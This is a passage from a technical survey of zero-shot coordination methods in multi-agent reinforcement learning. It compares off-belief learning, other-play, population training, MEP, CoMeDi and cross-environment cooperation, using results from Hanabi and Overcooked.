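$\pi_0$ usually acts at random. A random player is no more likely to hint at a playable green card than at an unplayable one, so the receiver learns from a green hint only that the card is green. A policy that uses only such literal information is *grounded*.

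A grounded agent can still choose actions to inform its partner. In a small test game, Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light that Bob will see, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or end the game for 1 point. If the game continues, Bob gets 10 points for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, or gets 0.5 for not guessing.

- Self-play agents use the light as a code for the animal and earn 10 with their training partners. With strangers they earn 10 about half the time and lose 10 the rest, since the code is as likely to be the opposite one.
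- With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random, so it tells him nothing and he declines to guess. Alice does better by paying 5 to show him the animal, because she expects him to use what he sees. They earn 5, with strangers as well as with training partners.

Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning leads to a single policy for any given $\pi_0$ if players take turns. The meaning of past actions is fixed in advance, so an agent's best action depends only on later play, and the policy can be found by working back from the end of the game. The method also gives equally good actions equal probability, which leaves no ties to break. If players move simultaneously, the guarantee fails, because each player's best action again depends on what the other is learning to do. Designers can put simultaneous moves in a fixed order and hide each move until both are complete, but the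 order they choose may change the result.

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues first trained a network on random play to estimate what cards a player might be holding. At each step of training, the program drew a possible hand from these estimates, simulated the partner's reply, and used the result as the learning target. The agents scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. A team can therefore get nearly 21 points out of 25 without inferring anything from its partners' choices.

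The designers can then reuse the trained policy as the new $\pi_0$. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had taken them, and since level-1 agents give useful hints, it can infer that a hinted card probably matters. Each level adds one step of interpretation, which is the same in every training run. By level 4, scores reached 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play.

### K-level reasoning

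The idea of building up from random play is older and comes from behavioural economics. In *k-level reasoning*, a level-1 player chooses the best response to a random player, a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player, and so on. Off-belief learning treats only the partner's past moves as random, but a level-1 player treats the future ones as random too. In the animal game, level-1 Alice would take the reward of 1 and stop, because a Bob who plays randomly makes no use of what he sees.

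When Hu and colleagues tried k-level reasoning in their other-play work, cross-play scores in Hanabi never rose above 7 points in ten levels. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) found in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that scores depend heavily on the training schedule. Training five levels one after another gave a cross-play score of 17.17 at the top level, while training all five at the same time gave 22.14 in a fifth of the time. Another agent, trained to best respond to the whole hierarchy, reached 23.29.

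The failures of the version that trains levels one after another seem partly due to unfamiliar states. Its level-5 agents lost all three lives in 0.4% of games with the level-4 agent they had trained with, but in 19.8% of games with level-4 agents from other runs. In over 90% of the losses that Cui and colleagues examined, the agent predicted a gain from the fatal play and a loss from the safe alternatives, which suggests it had never learned to evaluate that situation. When all levels trained together, losses with unfamiliar level-4 agents fell to 0.6%. In this version, each agent's partner starts out nearly random and keeps changing, so the agent encounters more situations and can infer less from any single action.

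### Games whose symmetries nobody has listed

Other-play requires the designer to supply the symmetries, which is easy for Hanabi's colours but much harder in most other settings. Muglich and colleagues instead let agents learn symmetries, using a looser definition. An *expected return symmetry* is a relabelling that turns any of the best self-play policies into another equally good one, even if it changes the game. For example, if agents score a point immediately for matching on one choice and a step later for matching on another, swapping the two choices changes the game but not the total reward. Every ordinary symmetry is also an expected return symmetry.

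Each designer first trains several self-play agents and freezes them. A program then swaps two actions and trains a network to relabel what the agents observe so that they still score well. The relabellings that best preserve the score become the symmetries for other-play. In Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues tried 64 random swaps and kept 11 relabellings. Other-play scored 21.64 in cross-play with these 11, compared with 8.61 with the 120 true colour symmetries, which suggests that separate runs differ in many ways besides colour.

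The results in *OvercookedV2* are much weaker. In the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen, cross-play rose from 6.7 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162 to 28. The gap shrank mainly because the agents became much worse at working with their own partners. The method also fails in the two-lever game, because no relabelling of the levers turns "repeat" into "switch".

Forkel and colleagues don't need a list of symmetries. Their near-perfect Hanabi scores came from a larger bonus for keeping action choices random. In the lever game, a slight lean towards lever 4 grows because agents are rewarded for matching, while the bonus pushes the probabilities back towards equality. Forkel and colleagues prove that with a bonus above some threshold, training reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that policy respects every symmetry of the game. The proof assumes policies stored as a table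 and exact, continuous learning, so it doesn't strictly apply to neural networks. After training, the agents always take their most probable action.

The cross-play score of 24.45 in two-player Hanabi slightly exceeded the 24.30 that Forkel and colleagues got from six levels of off-belief learning, and a run took about 40 hours of computing instead of 240. But randomness can also hurt performance. In their version of the animal game, agents learned to give up 3 points to show Bob the animal. When showing it took 8 points, Alice ended the game for 1 point, although showing the animal would still have earned 2. With enough randomness to eliminate the private code, Bob guessed too unreliably for showing him the animal to be worth 8 points. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn.

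Removing conventions can also leave agents with nothing to coordinate on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five. Other-play agents matched no more often than chance, even with their training partners, and a large randomness bonus didn't help with strangers either. Benintendi and colleagues then gave each agent a map of what its partner's network was focusing on, and trained the agents to focus on the same cards. With this change, agents from separate runs matched 82% of the time. The comparison is uneven, since the other-play agents couldn't observe each other and so couldn't beat chance once the cards were shuffled. But it shows that some tasks need a signal during play, however carefully the designer removes conventions beforehand.

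Their tests in the simple Demo Cook kitchen also show how easily a designer can miss a symmetry. Gessler and colleagues had used other-play there, shuffling the ingredients, and got a cross-play score of 47. Benintendi and colleagues used the same shuffle but centred each agent's view on the agent itself, and got 117. With the original view, the agents had developed conventions tied to fixed positions in the kitchen, which shuffling ingredients doesn't prevent.

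### Partners who do have conventions

All these methods work best when the partner has had the same kind of training. Hu and colleagues therefore also paired their off-belief agents with three other kinds of Hanabi player, and Cui and colleagues did the same with k-level agents. Colour Bot signals playable cards mostly with colour hints, and Rank Bot does so with rank hints. Clone Bot learned to imitate people from about 209,000 games on an online site.

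| Agent | Cross-play | With Colour Bot | With Rank Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 21.77 | 4.05 | 22.81 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 10.83 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 | 16.76 |
| K-level, trained together | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.90 | 15.86 |
| K-level with a best response | 23.29 | 17.62 | 17.01 | 16.59 |

Other-play's score of 22.81 with Rank Bot is another cross-play score, because Rank Bot is an other-play agent. Other-play runs in Hanabi consistently learn to signal with ranks. They score well together because they share this convention, and they lose about 18 points when the partner signals with colours. The high cross-play score is therefore little evidence of whether other-play agents can handle unfamiliar conventions.

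Off-belief agents do much better than other-play agents with Colour Bot and Clone Bot, but they also have habits that don't suit every partner. From level 2 to level 4, their score with Colour Bot rose from 18.74 to 21.78, while their score with Rank Bot fell from 15.99 to 14.46. Each added level of interpretation helps with partners that interpret hints the same way, but can hurt with others. Even the literal level-1 agents score only 11 to 14 points with these partners. They ignore what a partner's hints imply, and the partner may read things into their hints that they didn't intend.

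Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, respond by preparing agents to meet conventions instead of removing them. They start with a pool of self-play partners, $\Pi^{train}$, each with its own private conventions, and train a newcomer $\pi_A$ to work with all of them:

$$\arg\max_{\pi_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_j \sim \Pi^{train},\ \phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\phi(\pi_A), \pi_j)\right].$$

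Relabelling the newcomer's view makes each partner appear to follow a different version of its convention in each game. A partner that stops at red and goes at green might seem to stop at blue and go at yellow. Other-play uses the same relabelling to make conventions useless, but here the partner's convention works and stays the same throughout the game, so the newcomer can gain by recognising it.

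Hammond and colleagues first tried this with ten identical levers and two rounds. Each partner always pulled the same lever, and the newcomer saw which one after the first round. With its five training partners, an ordinary newcomer guessed right one time in five in the first round and copied the partner in the second, for an average score of 1.2. Its average fell to 0.6 when partners could pull any of the ten levers, because it hadn't learned to copy those who pulled the five levers that were absent from training. The newcomer trained with relabelling averaged 1.1 with both groups, the highest average possible when a partner could pull any of ten levers.

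In Hanabi, newcomers trained with six SAD agents and were tested with the SAD agents left out of training. Relabelling raised their average score from 13.09 to 15.40. With other-play partners, which the newcomers had never met, it raised the average from 15.69 to 17.72. The newcomers gained partly by learning to read more conventions, and partly by relying more on rank hints and giving fewer colour hints, which might trigger an unexpected response. But relabelling lowered these newcomers' scores with off-belief agents, which need explicit colour information for about 65% of the cards they play.

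Relabelling also produces only variants of conventions already in the pool. Shuffling colours can turn a partner that signals with red into one that signals with blue, but not into one that signals with ranks. To include both kinds of convention, the pool needs partners whose strategies differ by more than their labels.

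## Does training with many partners produce general coordination?

Hammond and colleagues started from a ready-made pool of partners. Building a good pool is a research problem of its own, known as *population-based training*, which here means training one agent with a pool of varied partner policies. Given $K$ partners $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, training looks for the policy

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi, \pi_k).$$

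This sum has no term for strangers. Training improves the agent's cooperation with them only if the skills it needs for partners in the pool also work with partners outside it, so the result depends on which partners the pool contains.

*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent trained with a narrow pool of partners can fail with new ones. Most of the self-play agents in its Overcooked pools specialised in fetching onions, so an agent that trained with them rarely needed to fetch onions itself. When it met four new partners, scripted to play in different ways, it almost never put an onion in a pot, and every training run produced an agent that scored zero with at least one of the four.

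### Fictitious co-play

The standard recipe comes from Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They call it *fictitious co-play*, and it has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, with nothing different between them except the random seed.
2. Keep three versions of each: the untrained network, the version that reaches half of the final reward, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners at no extra training cost.
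3. Freeze all 96 and train one new agent with partners drawn from them at random.

The seeds are meant to produce partners with different conventions, and the early versions are meant to add different levels of skill. The partners are frozen and can't adapt to the new agent, so it has to adapt to them. The new agent also has a memory, so it can use what its partner did earlier in the game.

Strouse and colleagues compared fictitious co-play with self-play, with a population of 32 agents that all train together, and with an agent trained with a model of human play. They tested each with three kinds of partner: a human proxy, a varied group of held-out self-play agents, and untrained networks. Fictitious co-play delivered the most soups with all three. When paired with the human proxy, it even did better than the agent that had trained with a similar proxy.

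They then changed the pool to see which parts of it mattered. The scores are soups delivered per game, averaged over five kitchens:

| Test partner | Full method | No early versions | Varied network designs | Varied designs, no early versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

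Thirty-two fully trained agents with different seeds make a surprisingly poor pool of training partners. Adding earlier checkpoints of those agents more than doubles the score with the human proxy, while varying the network architecture helps only when the checkpoints are missing. This fits a later finding by Gessler and colleagues that most of the difficulty with strangers in the original Overcooked came from unfamiliar states. A partially trained agent leaves objects in odd places and blocks the way, so its partner practises in a wider range of states.

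The bottom row is the least convincing test of generalisation, because a third of the training pool consisted of untrained networks. It also suggests that the agent partly learned to manage without help, since the team delivered 8.6 soups with a partner acting more or less at random, and most of those were due to the agent.

### Rewarding variety in the pool

Different seeds don't guarantee different behaviour, so several methods reward the pool's members for being different. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, do this with the pool's average policy,

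$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a \mid s),$$

which gives the probability that a randomly chosen member takes action $a$ in state $s$. On top of the game's reward, a member that takes action $a$ receives a bonus of $-\alpha \log \bar{\pi}(a \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. If all five members of a pool always turn left at some spot, turning left earns no bonus. If only one of the five ever turns left there, it earns about $1.6\alpha$ each time. Maximising the bonus maximises the entropy of the average policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads over the actions. The method goes by the initials MEP.

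The bonus clearly changes behaviour. In Counter Circuit, the pool's entropy rose from 0.99 without the bonus to 1.79 with a large one. That is about the maximum for a cook's six possible actions ($\ln 6 \approx 1.79$). With the large bonus, every action was therefore about equally likely across the pool, as it would be if the cooks acted at random.

The second half of the method is meant to keep the agent from raising its average score by improving with easy partners and neglecting hard ones. Zhao and colleagues rank the partners by how badly the agent currently does with them and draw the difficult ones more often. Taken to the extreme, this would maximise the agent's score with its worst partner, $\min_k J(\pi, \pi_k)$. They also prove that if some member of the pool plays almost like the stranger, the agent's score with the stranger can't fall far below its score with that member. This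 guarantee is weak when no member plays much like the stranger.

With human proxies, a pool built from five MEP agents beat fictitious co-play with ten in all five kitchens. Later comparisons disagree on how much MEP's entropy bonus helps. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) gave both methods 36 partners. MEP led by about 110 points to 94 in Counter Circuit, and the two were nearly level in Coordination Ring. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, MEP had a population of 4 while fictitious co-play had 30 partners, and MEP scored lower, by 83 to 107 in Counter Circuit and 43 to 140 in Forced Coordination. Pool size and tuning seem to matter at least as much as the bonus.

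### Partners that sabotage strangers

Two cooks can take different routes to the onions and still divide the work in the same way. A bonus for unusual actions counts them as different, although either could replace the other without anyone noticing. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, propose comparing partners by cross-play instead. Suppose the pool $D$ will meet strangers, and each stranger gets the member that suits it best. Adding a new convention $\pi_n$ then improves the expected score by at least

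$$p(\pi_n)\left[J(\pi_n, \pi_n) - \max_{\pi^* \in D} J(\pi_n, \pi^*)\right],$$

where $p(\pi_n)$ is the probability of meeting a stranger who plays like $\pi_n$. If the new convention scores 200 with itself and an existing member already scores 190 with it, there is little to gain. If the best existing member scores 50, there is a lot.

The obvious method is to train conventions one after another, rewarding each for a high score in self-play and a *low* score with the most compatible earlier member of the pool. But an agent can get that low score by sabotaging the game. To sabotage only games with strangers, the agents learn what Sarkar and colleagues call a *handshake*, an opening move that tests whether the partner comes from the same training run. In one example, a cook first puts a plate in a strange place. A partner from its own training run picks the plate up, and the two then cook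 normally. If the plate stays where it is, the cook stops cooperating. The pool now scores as more diverse, but both conventions may cook in exactly the same way after the handshake. In the formula, $p(\pi_n)$ is almost zero, since hardly any real partner plays like that. Similar agents appeared in Hanabi, where they deliberately played unplayable cards to end the game early.

Sarkar and colleagues' repair, part of a method called CoMeDi, makes it risky to sabotage anyone. In *mixed play*, a game starts with moves drawn at random from self-play and cross-play, and at some unannounced moment it becomes ordinary self-play, where a high score counts. An agent that sees an untouched plate can no longer tell whether to ruin the game. Each new convention maximises

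$$J(\pi_n, \pi_n) - \alpha J(\pi_n, \pi^*) + \beta J_M(\pi_n, \pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the most compatible earlier convention and $J_M$ is the reward earned after the switch.

The test used a small game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five positions, must move at every step, and earn points for landing on the same spot. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first convention scored 1.37 out of 2 with a hand-written partner that leaned right, but only 0.38 with one that leaned left. Ideally, the second convention would work well with the partner that leaned left.

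- Without mixed play ($\beta = 0$), a player stepped off the line in 16% of games between the two conventions. The second convention also scored only 1.62 with itself.
- With $\beta = 0.5$, nobody stepped off, the second convention scored a perfect 2 with itself, and it got 1.38 with the left-leaning partner.
- With $\beta = 1$, the pressure to be different was too weak, and 24% of games between the two conventions got a perfect score.

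Mixed play doesn't always prevent sabotage. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) trained CoMeDi agents in Cramped Room and found that they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that a stranger couldn't finish a dish. The paper's own method, which lowers the score with strangers only where doing so helps self-play, kept that score high. Cramped Room apparently allows few truly different strategies, which is consistent with the two-point gap between self-play and cross-play that Gessler and colleagues measured there. In a kitchen with so little variety, agents rewarded for being incompatible can learn only sabotage.

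### A cook who dislikes onions

All the pools so far consist of agents trained to maximize the game's reward, at least when they play with their own kind. Yu and colleagues point out that people may have other goals. Their kitchen Distant Tomato accepts soups of three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are far away, so every member of a fictitious co-play pool learned to cook onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions puts tomatoes in the pot, the agent trained with that pool adds onions, and the mixed soup earns no reward.

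Their method, *hidden-utility self-play*, trains pairs in which one player maximises the game's reward and the other maximises a private reward

$$R_w = w \cdot \phi.$$

Here $\phi$ records events, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and $w$ sets the player's reward or penalty for each one. The program draws many random sets of weights, trains a pair for each, and keeps the biased players whose event counts differ most. The final pool of 36 is half these players and half MEP agents. Wang and colleagues' toolkit builds its test partners in much the same way, and *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* also uses random extra rewards to vary its pool.

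The resulting agent scored 277.9 with a scripted partner that only puts tomatoes in the pot, while agents trained with three other kinds of pool of the same size scored between 15.6 and 23.3. The script wasn't in the training pool, but the test still favours the method because the weights can express a preference for tomatoes. With human proxies in the onion-only kitchens, the advantage nearly disappeared. The agent scored about 107 to MEP's 110 in Counter Circuit, and 300 to 292 from one of the two positions in Asymmetric Advantages. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the proxies, which reproduce only a narrow part of how people play.

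They also prove that, for any partner whose behaviour depends only on the current state of the game, some private reward can account for that behaviour. The proof does not cover partners who change their behaviour as they get to know the agent. In practice, the designer must also think of the right events.

### Why did a population fail in Hanabi?

Hu and colleagues reported in 2020 that they had tried population training in Hanabi without success. Strouse and colleagues reported in 2021 that it worked very well in Overcooked. These results are easier to reconcile than they seem.

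First, the methods differed. Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four agents, and the agents in each population played and learned together. Partners who keep adapting to each other tend to settle on a shared convention, so a population of four can become one large self-play team. Strouse and colleagues used the same arrangement with 32 agents as a baseline in Overcooked, and it did worse than fictitious co-play there too.

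In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues rejected the method because of how the agents played, rather than because of low scores. Agents from the two populations averaged about 20 points together, compared with 23.5 within each population. Separately trained SAD agents scored only 2.52, though the comparison is unfair because those agents differed more in network design. The two populations used colour hints in quite different ways, but this did little damage to their joint score because they seldom gave any. A partner who did give colour hints would have had trouble playing with them.

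The effect also depends on the game. Training with early checkpoints exposes an agent to messy kitchens, but it is less clear that this helps the agent learn what a stranger's hint means. That may be why fictitious co-play didn't close the gap in *OvercookedV2*.

In Hu and colleagues' lever game, even training with a frozen pool of partners wouldn't lead an agent to the 0.9 lever, because partners that have finished self-play training never pull it. Population training prepares an agent for partners like those in the pool, so it is closer to ad hoc teamwork than to zero-shot coordination in the strict sense.

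Later results show that populations can work in Hanabi when something keeps the members apart. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) introduced *scalable population training*, or ScaPT. Instead of training a separate network for each partner, it uses one large shared network with a small output module per partner. A training penalty discourages each module from favouring the action that another module has just chosen. The paper compared two-player agents, using pools of five for the population methods:

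| Method | With its own method's agents | With 40 self-play agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| MEP | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| ScaPT | 20.77 | 15.95 |

Off-belief learning scores almost perfectly when paired with agents trained the same way. When paired with self-play agents, whose private codes it was designed to ignore, it does worse than plain self-play. The two population methods do reasonably well in both columns, and ScaPT's lead over MEP is much smaller than the spread of about 3 points in the second column. When the researchers removed the penalty, the pool's members soon chose the same actions, and the agent trained with them did badly with strangers even though its training scores looked fine.

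### Do bigger pools help?

ScaPT's largest margin came from five-player Hanabi on a machine with limited memory. There it scored 11.39 with the self-play agents, against 6.69 for MEP. But MEP's usual design could fit only one partner into that memory, which is hardly a population. When both methods used the shared network, MEP came much closer. This also made it possible to vary the pool size, with these scores against the self-play agents:

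| Partners in the pool | MEP | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.08 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.84 | 11.35 |
| 8 | 10.48 | 11.39 |
| 15 | 8.25 | 9.10 |

The scores rise, flatten and then fall. The paper suggests that each algorithm has its own best pool size but doesn't explain the drop. Perhaps 15 modules on one shared network can't all learn to play well in a fixed amount of training. With only four seeds per method and a spread of up to 1.8 points, the exact peak is uncertain.

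A larger pool of partners isn't necessarily more varied. When Yu and colleagues kept all their biased players instead of filtering out near-duplicates, the pool grew from 36 to 54, but the agent trained with it did clearly worse in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit.

To separate the effect of partner variety from that of the number of partners, Teiletche and colleagues always trained the agent with eight partners but varied how many were distinct. A language model described different styles of play, such as a cook who only carries onions to the pot, and wrote a short program for each. With one or two distinct partners, the agent scored close to zero with at least one held-out partner in every run. With three or more, its lowest score rose sharply, to as much as 39 points on average. Adding a fourth distinct partner raised the average reward by 34%, after which the gains levelled off.

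This kitchen may allow only about four kinds of cook, since the work consists of loading onions, starting the pot, scooping the soup and serving it. A game with more conventions would presumably need more partners. The result was also unreliable. In the main comparison, the agent's score with its worst partner averaged 31.2, or about one and a half soups, with a standard deviation of 44.6 over five runs. CoMeDi averaged 11.2, MEP 2.3 and fictitious co-play 0.

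### Forcing partners to find another way

*State-blocked coordination*, from *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), uses a single policy to produce many partners. The program picks a state that came up during training and penalises the partner for getting near it. The partner still has to finish the task, so it looks for another way to do it. Because its policy takes the blocked state as an input, changing that input produces a different partner. The main agent isn't told what is blocked. It earns the game's normal reward and trains half the time with copies of itself and half with blocked partners. Some states, such as the one in which a cook picks up a plate, can't be avoided without ruining the game, and the program gradually learns to block these less often.

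These are the cross-play scores, with the four-goal task in the last row:

| Task | Self-play | MEP | Fictitious co-play | State-blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 83 | 107 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 143 | 166 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 205 | 227 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 43 | 140 | 160 |
| Four goals | 77 | 128 | 236 | 957 |

The result in the last row is the most impressive, because unfamiliar states alone can't easily explain it. Fictitious co-play built its pool from ten training runs, so its finished teams could have settled on at most ten of the 24 ways to divide the goals. In this task a state includes the positions of all four agents, so blocking one successful arrangement pushes the team towards another, and a single policy can reach many of them in turn.

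In Overcooked it is harder to tell what the blocking contributes, because it also sends partners down unusual paths, which would help with unfamiliar states. Gessler and colleagues scored 193 in Forced Coordination just by adding such states to self-play, although scores from separate implementations aren't strictly comparable. The new method also had its penalty tuned for each kitchen and used two borrowed components, random partner moves and a network that predicts the partner's next action. Removing the prediction network in Counter Circuit lowered the score from 168 to 142, still well above fictitious co-play, while removing the blocked partners lowered it to 38. So most of the score depends on the blocked partners, whichever of the two problems they solve. The method also led in trials with people, and in these kitchens it beat an agent trained on varied kitchens instead of varied partners.

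### What more partners can't supply

The number of possible conventions can grow much faster than any pool of training partners. Going from four agents and four goals to ten of each raises the number of ways to divide the goals from 24 to more than 3.6 million. A pool can only sample from these, so the agent has to learn something that carries over to the rest. An agent trained with a frozen pool can learn to follow its partners, but it gets no practice with partners who are learning to follow it. A pool made for a common-payoff game also gives the agent little practice with partners who profit at its expense.

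Even an agent trained with every possible partner couldn't identify a new partner's convention before the partner's actions revealed it. Suppose half of the partners in Hanabi use a certain hint to mean "discard your first card" and the other half use it to mean "play your second card". If they have all played identically up to that point, the agent must respond to both groups in the same way, so it can't be right with more than half of them on average. Hammond and colleagues' newcomers faced the same limit in the lever game, where they could copy a partner only after seeing its first pull.

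## Does varying the task teach more than varying the partner?

An agent trained with a pool of partners usually trains in a single kitchen. If the onions are moved, it may fail even with a partner it trained with. Training in many kitchens should fix that, and it might also help with strangers, because a habit like "always go clockwise round the counter" is useless in a kitchen without that counter.

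*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) studied both kinds of variety in four games: Overcooked, Capture the Flag, a traffic game and an apple-harvesting game. In one experiment, agents trained by self-play on between 1 and 10,000 program-generated levels. The more levels they trained on, the better they did on 100 new ones, and by about 1,000 levels the gap between their scores on familiar and new levels had almost disappeared. In some games, training on more levels also lowered their scores on the familiar ones.

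In a second experiment, McKee and colleagues kept the level the same and increased the population size from one agent to eight, or to sixteen in Capture the Flag. Larger populations showed more varied behavior in all four games, but their agents performed better only in Overcooked and Capture the Flag. The researchers didn't directly test whether training on varied levels prepares an agent for strangers better than training with varied partners does.

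### One partner, many layouts

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, made that comparison. Their method, *cross-environment cooperation* (CEC), is ordinary self-play, except that the environment changes from game to game. If $J_m$ is the score in environment $m$, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the collection of environments, training looks for

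$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\left[J_m(\pi, \pi)\right].$$

Population training averages over many partners in one environment, while CEC pairs the agent with a copy of itself and averages over many environments. CEC's formula has no term for strangers either, so any improvement in cooperating with them is a side effect.

Jha and colleagues first tried this in a small game called Dual Destination. A red and a blue agent start on opposite sides of a five-by-five grid with two green squares. The agents lose 1 point per step and earn 3 points per step while they stand on different green squares. In the fixed version, both green squares are equally far from both agents. One self-play pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, and another may learn the opposite. If red from the first pair is paired with blue from the second, both go up to the same green square.

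CEC agents trained with new starting positions and new green squares in each game. This makes "Red goes up" a bad rule, because up may lead away from both squares. The agents have to look for the squares in each game. Often one agent will be nearer to one of them, and both agents can see this, so they have a reason to leave that square to the nearer agent and the other square to its partner.

Jha and colleagues tested the agents on the fixed layout, which they had kept out of CEC's training. An ideal player loses 1 point on each of the three steps it needs to reach its square, then earns 3 − 1 = 2 points on each of the remaining 97 steps, for a total of 191. Dividing by 200, or 2 points for every step, gives a normalised reward of 0.955. CEC agents from separate runs scored 0.931 together on this layout and 0.966 on 100 new random layouts. Self-play agents did badly with strangers even on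 the layout they had trained on. Fictitious co-play, with its frozen pool of partners, did better there but failed once the positions changed.

Changing the layout doesn't rule out every private habit, though. "Red takes the square further to the left" works on almost any layout, just as some Hanabi codes still work however the colours are shuffled. CEC also seems to have trouble when there are more ways to succeed. In a harder version of the game, Jha and colleagues added two pink squares, so that the agents could take either the two green squares or the two pink ones. This raised the number of workable arrangements from two to four, and CEC's score with strangers on the fixed layout fell to 0.404. That was still higher than the scores for population training (0.251) and self-play (0.083).

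CEC agents also have a memory, which in principle lets them adjust to a partner during the game. Without it, they never reached a positive score in Dual Destination, even with copies of themselves, so this result doesn't show that memory helps with strangers in particular.

### A generator of kitchens

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can build about $10^{17}$ different kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, removes everything else, and puts onions, plates, pots and serving hatches in random places. It makes sure at least one of each is within reach, adds a second set, and sometimes rotates the whole kitchen by 90 degrees. The agents do not train on the five standard kitchens.

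The comparison included self-play, fictitious co-play and E3T, a form of self-play that makes the partner act partly at random and trains a network to predict that partner's actions. Agents using these three methods trained separately on each standard kitchen. Every agent trained for 3 billion steps.

On the five standard kitchens, CEC agents had the highest average cross-play score, even though they had not trained in those kitchens and the other agents had. This is the best evidence that varying the task can teach more than varying the partner. But the result depends on which partner-based method CEC is compared with, since the agents in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* beat an agent trained on varied kitchens.

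Agents trained with fictitious co-play or E3T scored zero in all 100 new kitchens from the generator. This is weak evidence about how well they cooperate with new partners, because an agent that has seen only one kitchen may not be able to make soup in another, whoever is helping. Jha and colleagues suggest that such agents learn sequences like "move to the third cell from the left and interact" instead of learning that onions go into pots.

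High cross-play scores could also mean that all CEC agents had learned the same habit, such as always moving clockwise. Jha and colleagues therefore paired agents from different algorithms, and CEC agents did about as well with these partners as population-trained agents did. In Counter Circuit, a CEC agent could work with both a self-play agent that had learned to go clockwise and another that had learned to go anticlockwise, although those two struggled together.

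### What fine-tuning costs

Jha and colleagues then made five copies of each CEC agent and trained each copy for another 100 million steps in one of the standard kitchens. Cross-play in that kitchen improved substantially. On the 100 new kitchens, the fine-tuned agents averaged 41.7, which was worse than before the extra training but far better than the zero scored by agents trained in only one kitchen.

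McKee and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off, in which variety helped on new levels and sometimes hurt on familiar ones. It is more surprising that fine-tuning improved play with strangers at all, because it consisted of self-play in a single kitchen, which usually produces habits that strangers don't share. Perhaps the agents could already handle most situations a stranger could create, so a few new habits did little harm.

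When Jha and colleagues added varied partners to CEC by combining it with E3T, so that half of the partner's behaviour was random, the average cross-play score on the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. On the new kitchens, the combination scored 58.1, higher than the fine-tuned agents. Jha and colleagues think the random partners made learning too noisy, and that the agents would need larger networks and more training. Even plain CEC was still improving when its training ended after 3 billion steps.

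### How new are the new kitchens?

The generator reuses the walls of the test kitchens. It rejects only kitchens whose layout exactly matches a test kitchen's, so a near-copy with one pot moved can stay in training. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, object that this amounts to training with knowledge of the test.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained Jha and colleagues' agents and tested them in 32 other kitchens, mostly made by mirroring, rotating and squeezing simple layouts. The average reward was 0.46, or about one soup every 43 games. They call the analysis preliminary, and a problem with the retraining could also explain the low score. The test used self-play, so the agents failed to cook in new kitchens even without an unfamiliar partner.

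Training agents without using the test kitchens is also hard. Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained agents on kitchens with freely placed walls and objects. When the placement was random, about a quarter of the kitchens were unsolvable. Their best method used a second program that learned which kitchens to build. Agents trained this way averaged 19.9 in the 32 kitchens but only 13.1 in the five standard ones, compared with 217 for agents trained in all five. With unfamiliar partners, the method's agents often did only slightly better than an agent acting at random. Variety alone is therefore not enough, and much of CEC's success in the standard kitchens may come from generating training kitchens that are similar to them.

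A single cook may be able to manage a solvable kitchen alone. Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Certifying cooperation*, point out that Jha and colleagues' generator doesn't check for this. They studied the issue in a grid game with coloured lasers. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so that a teammate can pass, but it earns nothing for doing so. They used a solver to sort the levels into those a team could finish without any such help and those it couldn't.

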